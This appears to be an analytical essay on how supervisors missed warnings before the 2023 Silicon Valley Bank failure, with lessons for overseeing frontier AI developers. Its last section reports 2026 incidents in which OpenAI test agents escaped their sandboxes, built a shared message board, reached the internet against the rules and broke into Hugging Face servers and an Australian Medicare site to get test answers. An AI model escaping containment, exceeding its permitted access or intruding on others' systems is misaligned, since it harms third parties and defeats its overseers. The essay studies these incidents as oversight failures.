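# Lessons from the 2023 bank failures for regulators of fast-moving AI

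## What happened at Silicon Valley Bank, and how banks and AI developers are overseen

Silicon Valley Bank was a Californian bank, founded in 1983, whose customers were mostly technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital funds that financed them. The state's financial regulator closed it on 10 March 2023. It was the third-largest bank failure in American history by assets, according to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026). Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former governor of the Federal Reserve, adds that the ranking somewhat overstates the failure's significance, because large banks have grown enormously and the government rescued several in 2008 that might otherwise have topped the list.

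Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the legal power to look inside the bank. They used it to record many of the weaknesses that later led to its failure, but this did not prevent the failure. The case matters to anyone overseeing AI companies because the leading ones also move fast and are hard to assess from outside. Some people, including the head of one of these companies, now look to bank supervision as a model.

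The most detailed account of the failure is a review published on 28 April 2023 by the Federal Reserve (2023), the American central bank. As Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve was an interested party, reviewing its own conduct as well as the bank's. Staff who had not supervised the bank directly wrote the review in under seven weeks. They had the benefit of hindsight, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) concedes, and might have reached other conclusions with more time. But they criticised their own institution harshly, which makes the review more credible. Its dates and figures are more reliable than its judgements about causes.

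### How the bank failed

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and puts the money into loans and bonds that are repaid over years. This mismatch is normal and central to banking, but Silicon Valley Bank took it to an extreme.

Before it failed, Silicon Valley Bank grew much faster than other banks of similar size. Its assets rose from 71 billion dollars in 2019 to more than 211 billion in 2021, according to *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve's short summary of the review. Median assets at 19 similar-sized banks grew by 33 per cent over the same years, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The bank grew because of a boom in venture capital. Interest rates were very low, so investors put large sums into start-ups, which deposited the money at the bank.

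The bank put a large part of these deposits into long-dated bonds, mostly mortgage bonds issued by the government or its agencies. The borrowers were very unlikely to default, but the bonds would lose value if interest rates rose, as they did sharply in 2022. When rates rise, buyers can get new bonds that pay more, so older bonds are worth less. The size of the loss depends on the bond's "duration", a measure in years of how long its owner waits for the money. As a rule of thumb, the price falls by the duration, in per cent, for each percentage point that rates rise. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* records an average duration of 6.2 years for the larger part of the bank's bonds, so a rise of two points would take about an eighth off their market price.

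Very little of this appeared in the headline accounts. A bank that declares it will hold a bond until it matures may carry the bond at cost and disclose the loss separately. If it sells some of those bonds, it generally has to mark down all the rest. A former Bank of England official estimated in *regulation is the scientist, supervision is the monster* that Silicon Valley Bank's hidden losses exceeded its shareholders' funds. Yet the bank looked stronger than its peers on the measure that the rules relied on most. At the end of 2022, its core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, was 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, against an average of 10 per cent at comparable large banks.

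American deposit insurance covered 250,000 dollars per depositor, and about 94 per cent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits by value were uninsured, against 41 per cent at its peers. While someone with 50,000 dollars in an account has little reason to hurry when a rumour starts, a start-up that pays its staff from a ten-million-dollar account has good reason to withdraw quickly, even if it thinks the bank is probably sound. A failing bank pays the first customers in full and may not have enough for the last. Many of the bank's uninsured depositors also had the same investors, so they heard the same rumours.

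Venture funding fell sharply in the second half of 2022. Start-ups drew down their deposits to keep operating, and the bank needed cash. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold 21 billion dollars of bonds at an after-tax loss of 1.8 billion and wanted to raise 2.25 billion in new capital. Depositors took this as a sign of distress. They withdrew more than 40 billion dollars the next day, and the managers expected them to withdraw over 100 billion more on 10 March, for a total of roughly 85 per cent of all deposits. The California regulator closed the bank that morning and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures deposits and winds up failed banks.

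The Federal Reserve reviewers put the bank's board and managers first among the causes. The managers had removed hedges, contracts that would have protected the bank against rising interest rates. When their internal risk measures looked bad, they changed the assumptions behind them.

Other banks collapsed in the same weeks. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had lent heavily against property and taken deposits from the digital-asset industry, on 12 March. Regulators closed First Republic, a San Francisco bank with wealthy customers and many uninsured deposits, on 1 May and sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase. Credit Suisse, a much larger Swiss bank with longer-standing troubles, agreed on 19 March to a takeover by its rival UBS, which the Swiss authorities had arranged.

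The US government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature to stop the panic from spreading. The FDIC first estimated that the two failures would cost its insurance fund $22.5 billion. GAO's second *Bank Supervision* report (November 2024) puts the net loss to the fund at $3.2 billion.

### Regulation and supervision

People often use "regulation" and "supervision" loosely, but the difference matters here. Regulation means general requirements, written in advance, that apply to every firm in a class. Supervision means the continuing inspection of individual firms by officials who can demand information and judge what has to change. In *Evolving Bank Supervision* (Hsu, 2024), Michael Hsu, then head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving.

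The liquidity coverage ratio is a good example of regulation. It takes the assets that a bank could quickly turn into cash and divides them by the cash that would flow out, net, over 30 days of stress. A bank under the full rule must keep the result at 100 per cent or higher. Anyone with the figures can check it. (Silicon Valley Bank was not yet under this rule when it failed.)

In November 2021, to give an example of supervision, examiners reviewed how Silicon Valley Bank planned for a shortage of cash and sent it six written demands, including one about its plan for raising emergency funds. Examiners had to read the plan, ask questions and judge whether it was good enough, because no ratio could settle that.

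Tarullo gives the most careful explanation of why banks need supervision as well as rules, which already fill half a dozen volumes. The rules try to limit the risk of failure, which nobody can measure directly, so they rely on proxies such as capital. Banks are opaque, and some of their business lines can grow quickly, so a bank may satisfy every proxy while its real risk climbs. Supervisors are supposed to notice when this happens. But Congress has never said how safe supervisors should make a bank, and Tarullo points out that this leaves them without a standard to work to and easy to blame after any failure.

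The two also overlap in practice. The former Bank of England official argues that a required ratio comes with scheduled reports, which supervisors do not receive without it. They must instead find the evidence in the bank's own files and then win a technical argument with confident executives. When there is a required ratio, they need only ask why the bank cannot meet it.

### The supervisor's ladder

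Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC. Their procedures differ in detail, but GAO describes a common pattern in which the measures grow more severe as a bank's condition worsens or its managers fail to respond. In order, the steps are these:

1. Examination. Officials go through the bank's records, question its managers and test how it controls risk. The law requires a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months, though the agencies may stretch the interval to 18 months, generally for banks with under 3 billion dollars in assets that meet certain conditions. At the large ones the work goes on all year, topic by topic.
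2. Rating. Examiners score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk; the initials give the scale its name, CAMELS. They also set an overall score, which is a judgement and not an average. Holding companies, which own banks, have separate scales.
3. Finding. The supervisor tells the bank in writing what is wrong and what it must fix. At the Federal Reserve this is a "matter requiring attention", or "immediate attention" if the problem is urgent.
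4. Informal agreement. The bank commits itself to a list of corrections, usually in a memorandum of understanding. The Federal Reserve generally uses this step for banks with an overall score of 3.
5. Formal order. The agency signs a binding written agreement with the bank, orders it to stop a practice, or fines it. Overall scores of 4 and 5 generally lead here.
6. Closure. The authority that licensed the bank shuts it, and the FDIC takes over what is left.

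The move from a milder step to a stronger one is escalation. The order is not rigid, since ratings and findings can come out of the same examination and a supervisor may skip a step in an emergency. What changes most on the way up is the pressure on the bank. Findings are confidential and carry no fine, as the trade publication Banking Dive explains, whereas the enforcement actions that may follow are public and generally do include one. (Informal agreements are the exception and normally stay private.)

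Most enforcement powers short of closing a bank are fairly recent. Tarullo recounts that under the banking law of the 1860s, the OCC's only real enforcement tool was to close a bank, which was so drastic that the agency often let violations pass. Congress gave the agencies the power to order a bank to stop unsafe practices only in 1966, and the power to fine in 1978.

Nearly every step depends on discretion, meaning an official's authority to decide whether and how to act when no rule settles the matter. The main exception is that the law requires supervisors to take increasingly severe measures once a bank's capital falls below set levels. A condition like this, fixed in advance and tied to a required response, is called a trigger. Silicon Valley Bank never set it off because its capital looked healthy. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that the bank had 31 open findings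 when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had spent more than seven months on an informal agreement but had not yet delivered it, and the bank went straight from the third step to the sixth.

### AI developers and their overseers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models acquire their abilities from enormous amounts of data and computing, rather than from instructions written by a programmer. One model can draft a contract, write code and, as an "agent", carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts between three and six frontier developers in the United States.

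AI developers' products change within months, partly because a developer can train an existing model further or connect it to new tools without starting again, then release the new version over the internet at once. Competition also speeds up change, and AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this last factor has become the main one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of that year. He calls the process recursive self-improvement, which in its full form means AI building more capable AI with no human involved. He sees the evidence first-hand but also has a commercial interest, so his dating is best treated as informed testimony. Even if change is slower than he thinks, an examiner who visited once a year could miss a whole generation of models.

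By December 2026, the frontier AI developers had published commitments about how they would test and restrict their own models. Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, examined some models and investigated some incidents, largely on terms that the companies had agreed to. A few laws imposed further duties. No American agency had a general power to examine a frontier developer, rate it, demand corrections and escalate if the developer failed to make them.

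Amodei wants to fill part of that gap with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to judge the training process as well as the finished model. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement and called on governments to require it of other AI companies. He cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

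Bank supervision offers a precedent for on-site oversight of AI developers, though a loose one. The OCC places some of its teams on-site at banks and keeps others in its own offices, according to GAO, and British supervisors tend not to station staff at banks permanently, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Supervisors' powers matter more than where they sit. A bank supervisor is a public official who can escalate to formal orders, while an evaluator invited in by a company can only look and report. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though it had had a dedicated supervisory team of about 20 people since 2021.

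Little has been written about what that failure means for AI. The LessWrong essay argues from bank supervision in general, and concedes that finance has agreed measures of risk that AI still lacks. Tarullo discusses AI, but as a tool that might help bank supervisors. Ndrecka's student poster on the bank's collapse, in *Economic, Financial, & AI Regulation*, has AI in its title but draws no lesson about it. Most of the comparison therefore has to be inferred from two separate records, and the banking record is far longer and better documented than the AI one. The conclusions deserve less confidence than the banking evidence they start from.

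## How supervisors saw the risks at Silicon Valley Bank and did not act in time

Bank supervisors normally keep their letters and ratings secret, so outsiders rarely learn what examiners knew before a bank failed. For Silicon Valley Bank, however, the Federal Reserve released more than two dozen confidential documents with its review, enough to date most of the steps its staff took. Newell (2023), in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell*, told a congressional subcommittee that the release was selective and glossed over who had made key decisions, and why. Newell is a banking lawyer and a senior fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, but he was speaking for himself.

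The Federal Reserve has a Board in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks. The San Francisco Reserve Bank examined Silicon Valley Bank, often jointly with the Californian regulator, and Board staff took part in the larger decisions. Until 2021, a team that covers banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets was responsible for Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank outgrew that group, a new team for large banks took over.

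### What examiners found, and when they told the bank

The table below tracks liquidity, governance and interest-rate risk, three weaknesses that the reviewers considered critical. Most of it comes from the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's holding company). The first two rows and some of the dates come from the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The Inspector General is the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, and the law requires it to investigate when a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million.

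On the five-point rating scale, 3 is the first unsatisfactory score. The last column gives the number of days from the date in the first column to the bank's closure on 10 March 2023.

| Date of letter or report | What examiners had found | Rating on the subject until then | What supervisors did next | Days to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2019 | Liquidity: funding came mainly from venture capital and private equity clients and could leave at short notice. One finding. | Liquidity: 1 | Kept the rating at 1 in 2020 and 2021 | 1,465 |
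| 11 February 2021 | Governance: weak control of information technology and suppliers. Several findings, and notice that an enforcement action was coming. | Management: 2 | Dropped the action and monitored the bank's progress | 757 |
| 3 May 2021 | Interest rates: the bank was breaching its own limit on long-term risk. No finding; an examiner proposed a milder "advisory". | Market risk: 2 | Saw further breaches in the next two examinations; put off a full review until late 2023 | 676 |
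| 2 November 2021 | Liquidity: unsuitable stress tests and an unrealistic plan for emergency funding. Six findings, two of them urgent. | Liquidity: 1 | Lowered the rating to 2 after 288 days | 493 |
| 31 May 2022 | Governance: inadequate board oversight, risk management and internal audit. Three urgent findings. | Management: 2 | Lowered the management and overall ratings to 3 after 78 days | 283 |
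| 17 August 2022 | Ratings letter, drawing together the work of 2021 and early 2022. | Overall: 2 | Began to draft an enforcement agreement and had not finished it when the bank closed | 205 |
| 15 November 2022 | Interest rates: the bank's model predicted rising income while income fell. One finding. | Market risk: 2 | Planned to lower the rating to 3 in early 2023 | 115 |

The 31 findings still open when the bank failed covered far more than these three subjects. In the Federal Reserve's list, about 14 concern information technology, data and suppliers, six concern liquidity, and one concerns interest rates. Twelve were urgent, and the oldest had been open since June 2019. The total is a crude measure of danger, because a larger team that looks harder will find more, and a weak password policy counts as much as a missing source of cash. But it does show that the bank had many problems left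 to fix and that their number had not led to drastic action.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco never delivered its enforcement agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023). The draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day Silicon Valley Bank closed, and names as parties the bank, its holding company, the Reserve Bank and the Californian regulator. According to the Federal Reserve, it covered oversight by the boards and senior managers, and the programmes for risk management, information technology, liquidity risk, suppliers and internal audit. The Federal Reserve's list does not include interest-rate risk as a separate item.

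### Where the time went

The action lag is the time from the first recorded sign of a problem to a measure that changes the outcome. At Silicon Valley Bank no measure changed the outcome, so the lag lasted until the bank's closure. The lag has four overlapping parts: noticing a problem, understanding its significance, deciding what to do, and making the measure take effect. A few of the delays below could fit more than one part.

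#### Noticing

Examiners noticed the basic danger early, reporting in March 2019 that the bank's deposits were concentrated and potentially volatile and that managers had no formal approach to the problem. They took another two and a half years to recognize how poorly the bank had prepared for an outflow.

Supervisors missed the problem largely because they had stopped looking closely. Their guidelines called for lighter reviews where risk seemed low or a bank's practices seemed satisfactory. Liquidity had the top rating, so one examiner would typically cover it along with interest rates and the bond portfolio. Examiners found little in these light reviews, which supported the top rating and justified another light review. Similarly, years of satisfactory ratings for interest-rate risk made a deep examination seem less urgent.

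The standard measures were misleading too. One common ratio compared total assets with "core" deposits, which exclude large fixed-term deposits and deposits bought through brokers. Silicon Valley Bank's funding looked stable by this measure because a start-up's ten-million-dollar current account counted as core. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve ranked banks by their exposure to industries such as restaurants and hotels, judged Silicon Valley Bank to be low risk, and cancelled five planned examinations of it in 2020. The bank's assets reached 113 billion dollars by the end of that year.

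Once specialists examined the bank's liquidity properly, they found problems quickly. They started on 16 August 2021 and delivered six findings 78 days later. No such team ever examined interest rate risk. The new supervisors discussed scheduling an examination for 2022, but they gave priority to governance and liquidity and deferred it to the third quarter of 2023.

Other people inside the Federal Reserve had noticed the risk by then. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes a special internal report from June 2022 that ranked banks by their unrealised bond losses relative to core capital. Silicon Valley Bank was on the list and was larger than any bank ranked above it. The reviewers could not establish how this kind of analysis had influenced the examiners' work.

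#### Grasping the significance

In March 2019, examiners issued a finding on Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity but, in the same report, rated its liquidity 1, the best score, because the bank had ample funds on favourable terms. The Inspector General's staff thought the examiners had missed a chance to lower the rating.

The six findings of November 2021 meant that the bank could not reliably estimate how much cash it would need in a crisis. Supervisors nevertheless kept treating its stock of cash and bonds as sufficient, and said so in the ratings letter of August 2022. The reviewers found this hard to defend because it is difficult to say whether a bank has enough liquidity without an acceptable stress test.

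By then the bank's own figures were getting worse. From 1 July 2022 a federal rule required it to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, as measured by its internal model. By the end of August it was about $18 billion short. Managers and supervisors called the shortfall "operational" because the bank owned the bonds but had not arranged enough ways to turn them into cash. The reviewers called the shortfall an apparent breach of the rule and thought it should have led to an urgent finding and lower ratings.

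In October, managers changed the assumptions in the model, which cut the requirement by roughly $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew of the change and planned to examine it during a review that started in January 2023.

That review was unfinished when the bank failed, but its preliminary results indicate how far supervisors were from imagining the run. Examiners doubted the bank's assumption that many depositors under stress would wait more than 30 days before withdrawing their money. In the worst case they tested, another 27 billion dollars left within those 30 days, whereas in March customers withdrew more than 40 billion dollars in one day.

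Supervisors were just as slow to see what the bank's breaches of its interest-rate limit meant. The limit applied to the "economic value of equity", an estimate of what the bank's assets are worth today minus what it owes, recalculated for a rise or fall in rates. The bank had breached it on and off since 2017. Examiners saw breaches in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but did not issue a finding until 561 days after the report on the 2020 examination. Even then, the finding concerned the quality of the bank's forecasts, not how much interest-rate risk it was taking.

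On 14 February 2023, 24 days before the bank closed, staff briefed the Board of Governors on banks with large unrealised losses and used Silicon Valley Bank as an example. They told the governors that such banks faced "significant safety and soundness risks". They proposed next steps including training for examiners and an information session for the industry.

#### Deciding

By the autumn of 2021, the new team had seen enough to consider giving the holding company a failing rating for governance. But colleagues had rated management satisfactory only months earlier, and the team and Board staff doubted they could justify reversing that rating so soon. They postponed the ratings by six months to gather more evidence. As a result, the bank's first downgrade since at least 2017 came 288 days after the liquidity findings.

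The evidence came from a governance examination that began in March 2022 and led to the three urgent findings in May. The holding company then received the grade "Deficient-1", the milder of two failing grades. Under the Federal Reserve's procedures, supervisors are expected to take informal enforcement action after this grade unless they have good reason not to, but there is no set date for doing so.

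The draft agreement needed approval from the San Francisco supervisors, the Federal Reserve Board's supervision staff and lawyers, and the Californian regulator. They also delayed it while considering whether upcoming examinations might add to it. The reviewers' figure of more than seven months roughly fits a start on 21 July 2022, when supervisors first presented the new ratings to the bank's board. The agreement belongs here because nobody had yet approved its terms, though it could also go under "taking effect", since supervisors had settled on some kind of agreement by August.

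Each pause was defensible on its own, because a downgrade can block a bank's expansion and supervisors need evidence to impose one fairly. But they applied the usual standard of proof to a bank that was changing unusually fast. Its assets passed $200 billion while they prepared to revise its May 2021 ratings.

#### Taking effect

In November 2021, supervisors found weaknesses in the bank's plan for emergency funding, but 493 days later the bank had only partly fixed them. In July 2022 it had promised to arrange more ways of borrowing against its bonds. By March 2023 it had not arranged enough of them, had pledged little collateral at the discount window and had made no test transactions there.

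The bank was also slow to fix its governance. Its chief risk officer left in April 2022, after supervisors and the bank had both concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size, and the search for a successor lasted until December. Federal rules required the bank to fill the post, but supervisors chose not to record a violation because it was looking for a replacement. The May findings also required the bank to hold executives accountable for managing risk. It was still redesigning its bonus scheme when it failed, and paid several executives cash bonuses for 2022 on the day it closed.

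Supervisors delayed one downgrade for purely administrative reasons. On 1 November 2022 they agreed to lower the rating for market risk to 3. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022) told the chief executive that new ratings would come in the first quarter of 2023, so that two rating cycles could run together to "reduce redundancy". The bank closed 129 days after the decision, still rated 2.

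Delivering the supervisory agreement sooner in the bank's last year might not have saved it. The draft dealt mostly with programmes and oversight, which take months to rebuild. By 2022 the bank had few good options anyway, since selling its bonds meant recognising the losses on them. Supervisors could have demanded more cash or temporary limits on risk, and the reviewers think they should have. But acting before the bonds lost value would have cost the bank less, so the failure to grasp the bonds' significance probably mattered more than the failure to deliver the agreement.

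### Five explanations

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, led the review and wrote in his covering letter to Federal Reserve (2023) that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". The review attributes this partly to a change of policy after 2018, under earlier leadership. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. They also felt they must not apply large-bank standards to a bank before it reached the threshold.

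The best single piece of evidence that a change of policy discouraged supervisors from acting is the enforcement action on information technology that they announced to the bank in early 2021 and then abandoned. The reviewers report that staff dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. In the Inspector General's less clear-cut account, staff learned that the Board's lawyers would need to review the agreement, debated whether the technology problems justified a lower management rating, consulted California's regulator, and settled on monitoring. Both accounts can be true, since procedural hurdles are more discouraging to people who expect a refusal. But the Inspector General's account would make sense even without a change of policy.

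The policy explanation also doesn't fully fit the dates. Supervisors had already given the bank's liquidity the top rating in March 2017, before the change. Barr took office in July 2022, so supervisors drafted nearly all of the undelivered agreement under him, though habits can outlast the leaders who encouraged them. The reviewers admit that no formal policy required more proof and that the effect of the shift is hard to judge. The explanation was also convenient for Barr, who wanted stricter supervision. It is plausible for the hesitation of 2021, but it does little to explain why examiners thought the bank was sound.

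The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General put more weight on supervisors' failure to adapt as the bank grew. It found that the team for mid-sized banks kept using a framework, and a model for allocating examiners' hours, that the Federal Reserve had designed for banks with less than 50 billion dollars in assets. Scheduled hours on Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Recruitment for the new team then lagged behind the bank's growth. The San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more people in March 2021 and the Board approved the last of them in June, but key members were still arriving in August 2022. The team was approved for 20 people but had 15 full-time staff that December, five of whom worked on financial resilience.

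Short staffing explains the delay in noticing the problems better than anything else does. In August 2021, much the same organisation sent in a better-staffed team, which found fundamental weaknesses within weeks. But staffing cannot explain why this larger team, which had the six findings and the failed stress tests, still described the shortfall as operational. Nobody above the team saw a problem either, and Board staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.

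GAO, the congressional auditor, focused on the lack of any requirement for supervisors to take stronger action when a bank left problems unfixed. The record of 2022 supports this. Findings stayed open for years without any automatic consequence, and the presumption that followed the failing grade had no deadline. A duty to escalate could have sped up decisions, but its value would have depended on what triggered it. A duty tied to ratings would not have led to action in November 2021, because liquidity was still rated 1.

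Newell argues that supervisors were "plenty assertive" but examined committees, policies and procedures when they should have examined the bank's financial condition. His clients and colleagues would welcome fewer demands of that kind, but the record supports much of his argument. The bank had fourteen open findings on technology and data and only one on interest rates, and in 2022 supervisors chose to examine governance before interest rates. The Inspector General, who has no obvious reason to side with the banks, also concluded that the large-bank supervisors tended to focus on risk management and processes.

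He overstates the case on liquidity. The supervisors' findings of November 2021 addressed the central problem, including the bank's failure to distinguish between depositors who would stay and those who would flee. But supervisors did not conclude from the bank's flawed way of measuring liquidity risk that its liquidity might be in trouble.

Eric Rosengren, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, and Niccolo Comati give the most far-reaching explanation in *Failure of SVB Oversight* (2026). They argue that American supervisors act when losses appear and not when a bank takes the risk. They trace Silicon Valley Bank's balance sheet back to 2008, when its assets first passed 10 billion dollars. By 2012 securities made up 55 per cent of its assets. For the ten years before it failed, its share of uninsured deposits was close to the 99th percentile of American banks with between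 10 and 250 billion dollars in assets. The bank grew enormously, but on their reading its basic bet hardly changed, and the bet made money while interest rates stayed low.

Supervisors appear to have had several chances to press for change. In 2014 the bank began moving bonds into the accounting category that keeps losses out of the headline figures. Before the pandemic, its hidden losses relative to equity were already above the 95th percentile. In June 2021 the Federal Reserve Board approved the bank's purchase of Boston Private, which also relied on large uninsured deposits, without first requiring a thorough liquidity stress test. The supervisory documents go back only to 2017, so what examiners told the bank before then is unknown, and the earlier missed chances are partly guesswork.

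The strongest support for their view is an episode they do not discuss. On 11 October 2022 supervisors met to settle the ratings from that year's examination and kept the market risk rating at 2. The bank's managers then disclosed that interest income would fall in the fourth quarter, although their model had predicted a rise. On 1 November supervisors met again and lowered the rating to 3. The profit forecast had changed in those three weeks, but the bonds were practically the same, and the bank had been in breach of the limit for years and had removed its hedges months before.

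The May 2021 ratings show the same pattern. The reviewers found that supervisors had kept the bank's management rating at 2 because the bank was performing well and its weak controls had not yet caused any harm. Neither a timid policy nor a staff shortage easily explains these two decisions. The examiners had the information but worried less about it because the bank's results were good.

The downgrades of August 2022 do not fit this explanation, because they rested mainly on governance and supervisors made them while they still considered the bank's finances satisfactory. Supervisors could therefore act on a faulty process before losses appeared, but they waited for bad results when the fault lay in the balance sheet. This difference is close to Newell's complaint, and the two explanations explain more together than either does alone. Examiners had manuals full of standards for what a risk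 committee should do, but only general guidance on how large a bet on interest rates was too large.

There is a serious objection to acting on risks earlier. A supervisor who had challenged Silicon Valley Bank's business in 2012 would have faced a decade of rising profits and managers with every reason to say the warning had been wrong. Unusual ratios also turn up at many banks that survive, and Rosengren and Comati find much the same names at the top of the rankings in 2025 as at the end of 2022. Their partial answer is that Silicon Valley Bank was extreme in both its deposits and its bonds, and that no bank in 2025 combined the two in the same way. Looking at the combination would have produced a much shorter list of banks to worry about, but it would not have helped supervisors predict when rates would rise.

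### Signature and Credit Suisse

The FDIC, which supervised Signature Bank, was also slow to act, which suggests that the cause did not lie in one institution's culture. Its examiners had repeatedly criticised Signature's planning for a shortage of cash, and managers were slow to respond. Yet the bank's overall rating stayed at 2 until 11 March 2023, the day before it closed. In a review published on the same day as the Federal Reserve's, the FDIC concluded that it could have escalated sooner and described a serious shortage of staff in its New York office.

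The Federal Reserve's leaders had no authority over the FDIC examiners at Signature Bank, so a change of policy at the Federal Reserve cannot be the whole explanation. But the two agencies used the same rating system, answered to the same Congress and shared much of their training and tradition. Signature's case therefore weakens the argument that one agency was to blame more than it weakens the argument that the American approach as a whole was at fault.

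FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, supervised Credit Suisse under different laws. In its December 2023 review, FINMA counted more than a hundred on-site inspections between 2018 and 2022, several hundred demands for correction, and eleven completed enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. Even so, the bank's scandals and losses continued. FINMA had no power to fine the bank and later asked for that power. Most of the delay at Credit Suisse came after FINMA's decisions, in getting a large and resistant company to change, whereas the most damaging delay at Silicon Valley Bank came before supervisors made their decisions.

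All three reviews are self-assessments and concern banks that collapsed. Nobody has a comparable record of cases in which examiners raised a concern and the bank dealt with it without the public finding out. Newell, though critical, told the subcommittee that supervision generally "succeeds quietly" when it works. The three failures are therefore good evidence of how warnings can be ineffective, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

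## Delays between warning and action in the AI incidents of 2026

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the evidence in their own files and the legal power to act on it. When AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, most of the evidence was in the developers' logs, which no American agency had a general power to inspect. The four parts of the bank's action lag (noticing, grasping the significance, deciding, taking effect) also apply to these incidents, but the company has to take the extra step of telling outsiders who could act.

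Three incidents are dated reliably enough to measure the delay between warning and action. In each, a developer was training or testing AI agents and did not intend them to break into any real organisation's systems.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards switched off so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated test environments meant to keep them off the internet. They found ways out and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, might hold the answers to their tests. They took control of some of its servers between 11 and 13 July.

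According to the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August, an agent that lacked a file left a note on 12 May asking for it in an internal service that many agents shared. Other agents found the notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around then, about two weeks after the 12 May note, an internal team noticed some of the internet traffic and an agent using the board.

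On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. The service crashed a week later, and on 5 July responders found that agents had taken over its administration. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the route the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early the next day and had a new message board by the afternoon. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

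Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blogger's summary of the company's findings. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer asking whether its data were safe. It discovered its part in the attack only after a 19 July alert about a separate intrusion by agents into its own systems. Staff following up that alert found stolen Hugging Face credentials and made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

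Most of the delay was the time it took to understand what the warning signs meant. OpenAI had seen agents talking to each other and reaching the internet 46 days before the attack. Once staff took the problem seriously, they moved quickly, and on 19 July they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. A panel of scientists set up by the UN General Assembly reached a similar view in a brief of 21 September. As *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

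According to OpenAI's chronology, the staff on call knew by 27 June about the message board and knew that agents were moving through the network, yet judged that the test could go on. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners made a similar judgment when they called an 18-billion-dollar shortfall "operational". In both cases, people described the facts correctly but classified them as less serious than they were.

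The staff on call could have stopped the test on 27 June, and their managers could have kept it stopped after 5 July. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board then, though responders had identified it eight days earlier. They fixed a software security flaw, but the larger problem was the agents' persistence in looking for such flaws, which remained when testing resumed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

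The delay may also have made the agents harder to contain. OpenAI notes that the research model behind most of the attack had been in training during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were open. If the model learned then that such tools help complete a task, that would help explain why its agents rebuilt the board so fast. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. This would be a difference from Silicon Valley Bank, whose losses grew while supervisors waited but which did not learn anything from the delay.

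Outsiders have examined only part of this record. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is based on six days at OpenAI's premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They established that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been involved (Greenblatt, 2026). But OpenAI limited the review to 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), which left out the missed warnings of May, June and early July. For those weeks, the public depends mostly on OpenAI's word. The company admits embarrassing mistakes, as the Federal Reserve did, and had outside security advisers validate its main findings. But the Federal Reserve also published confidential documents that readers could check.

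No public authority appears in OpenAI's chronology before the company's public disclosure on 21 July. Nothing suggests that any official knew about the May and June warnings in time to act on them.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agency called Services Australia runs the site. The best account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

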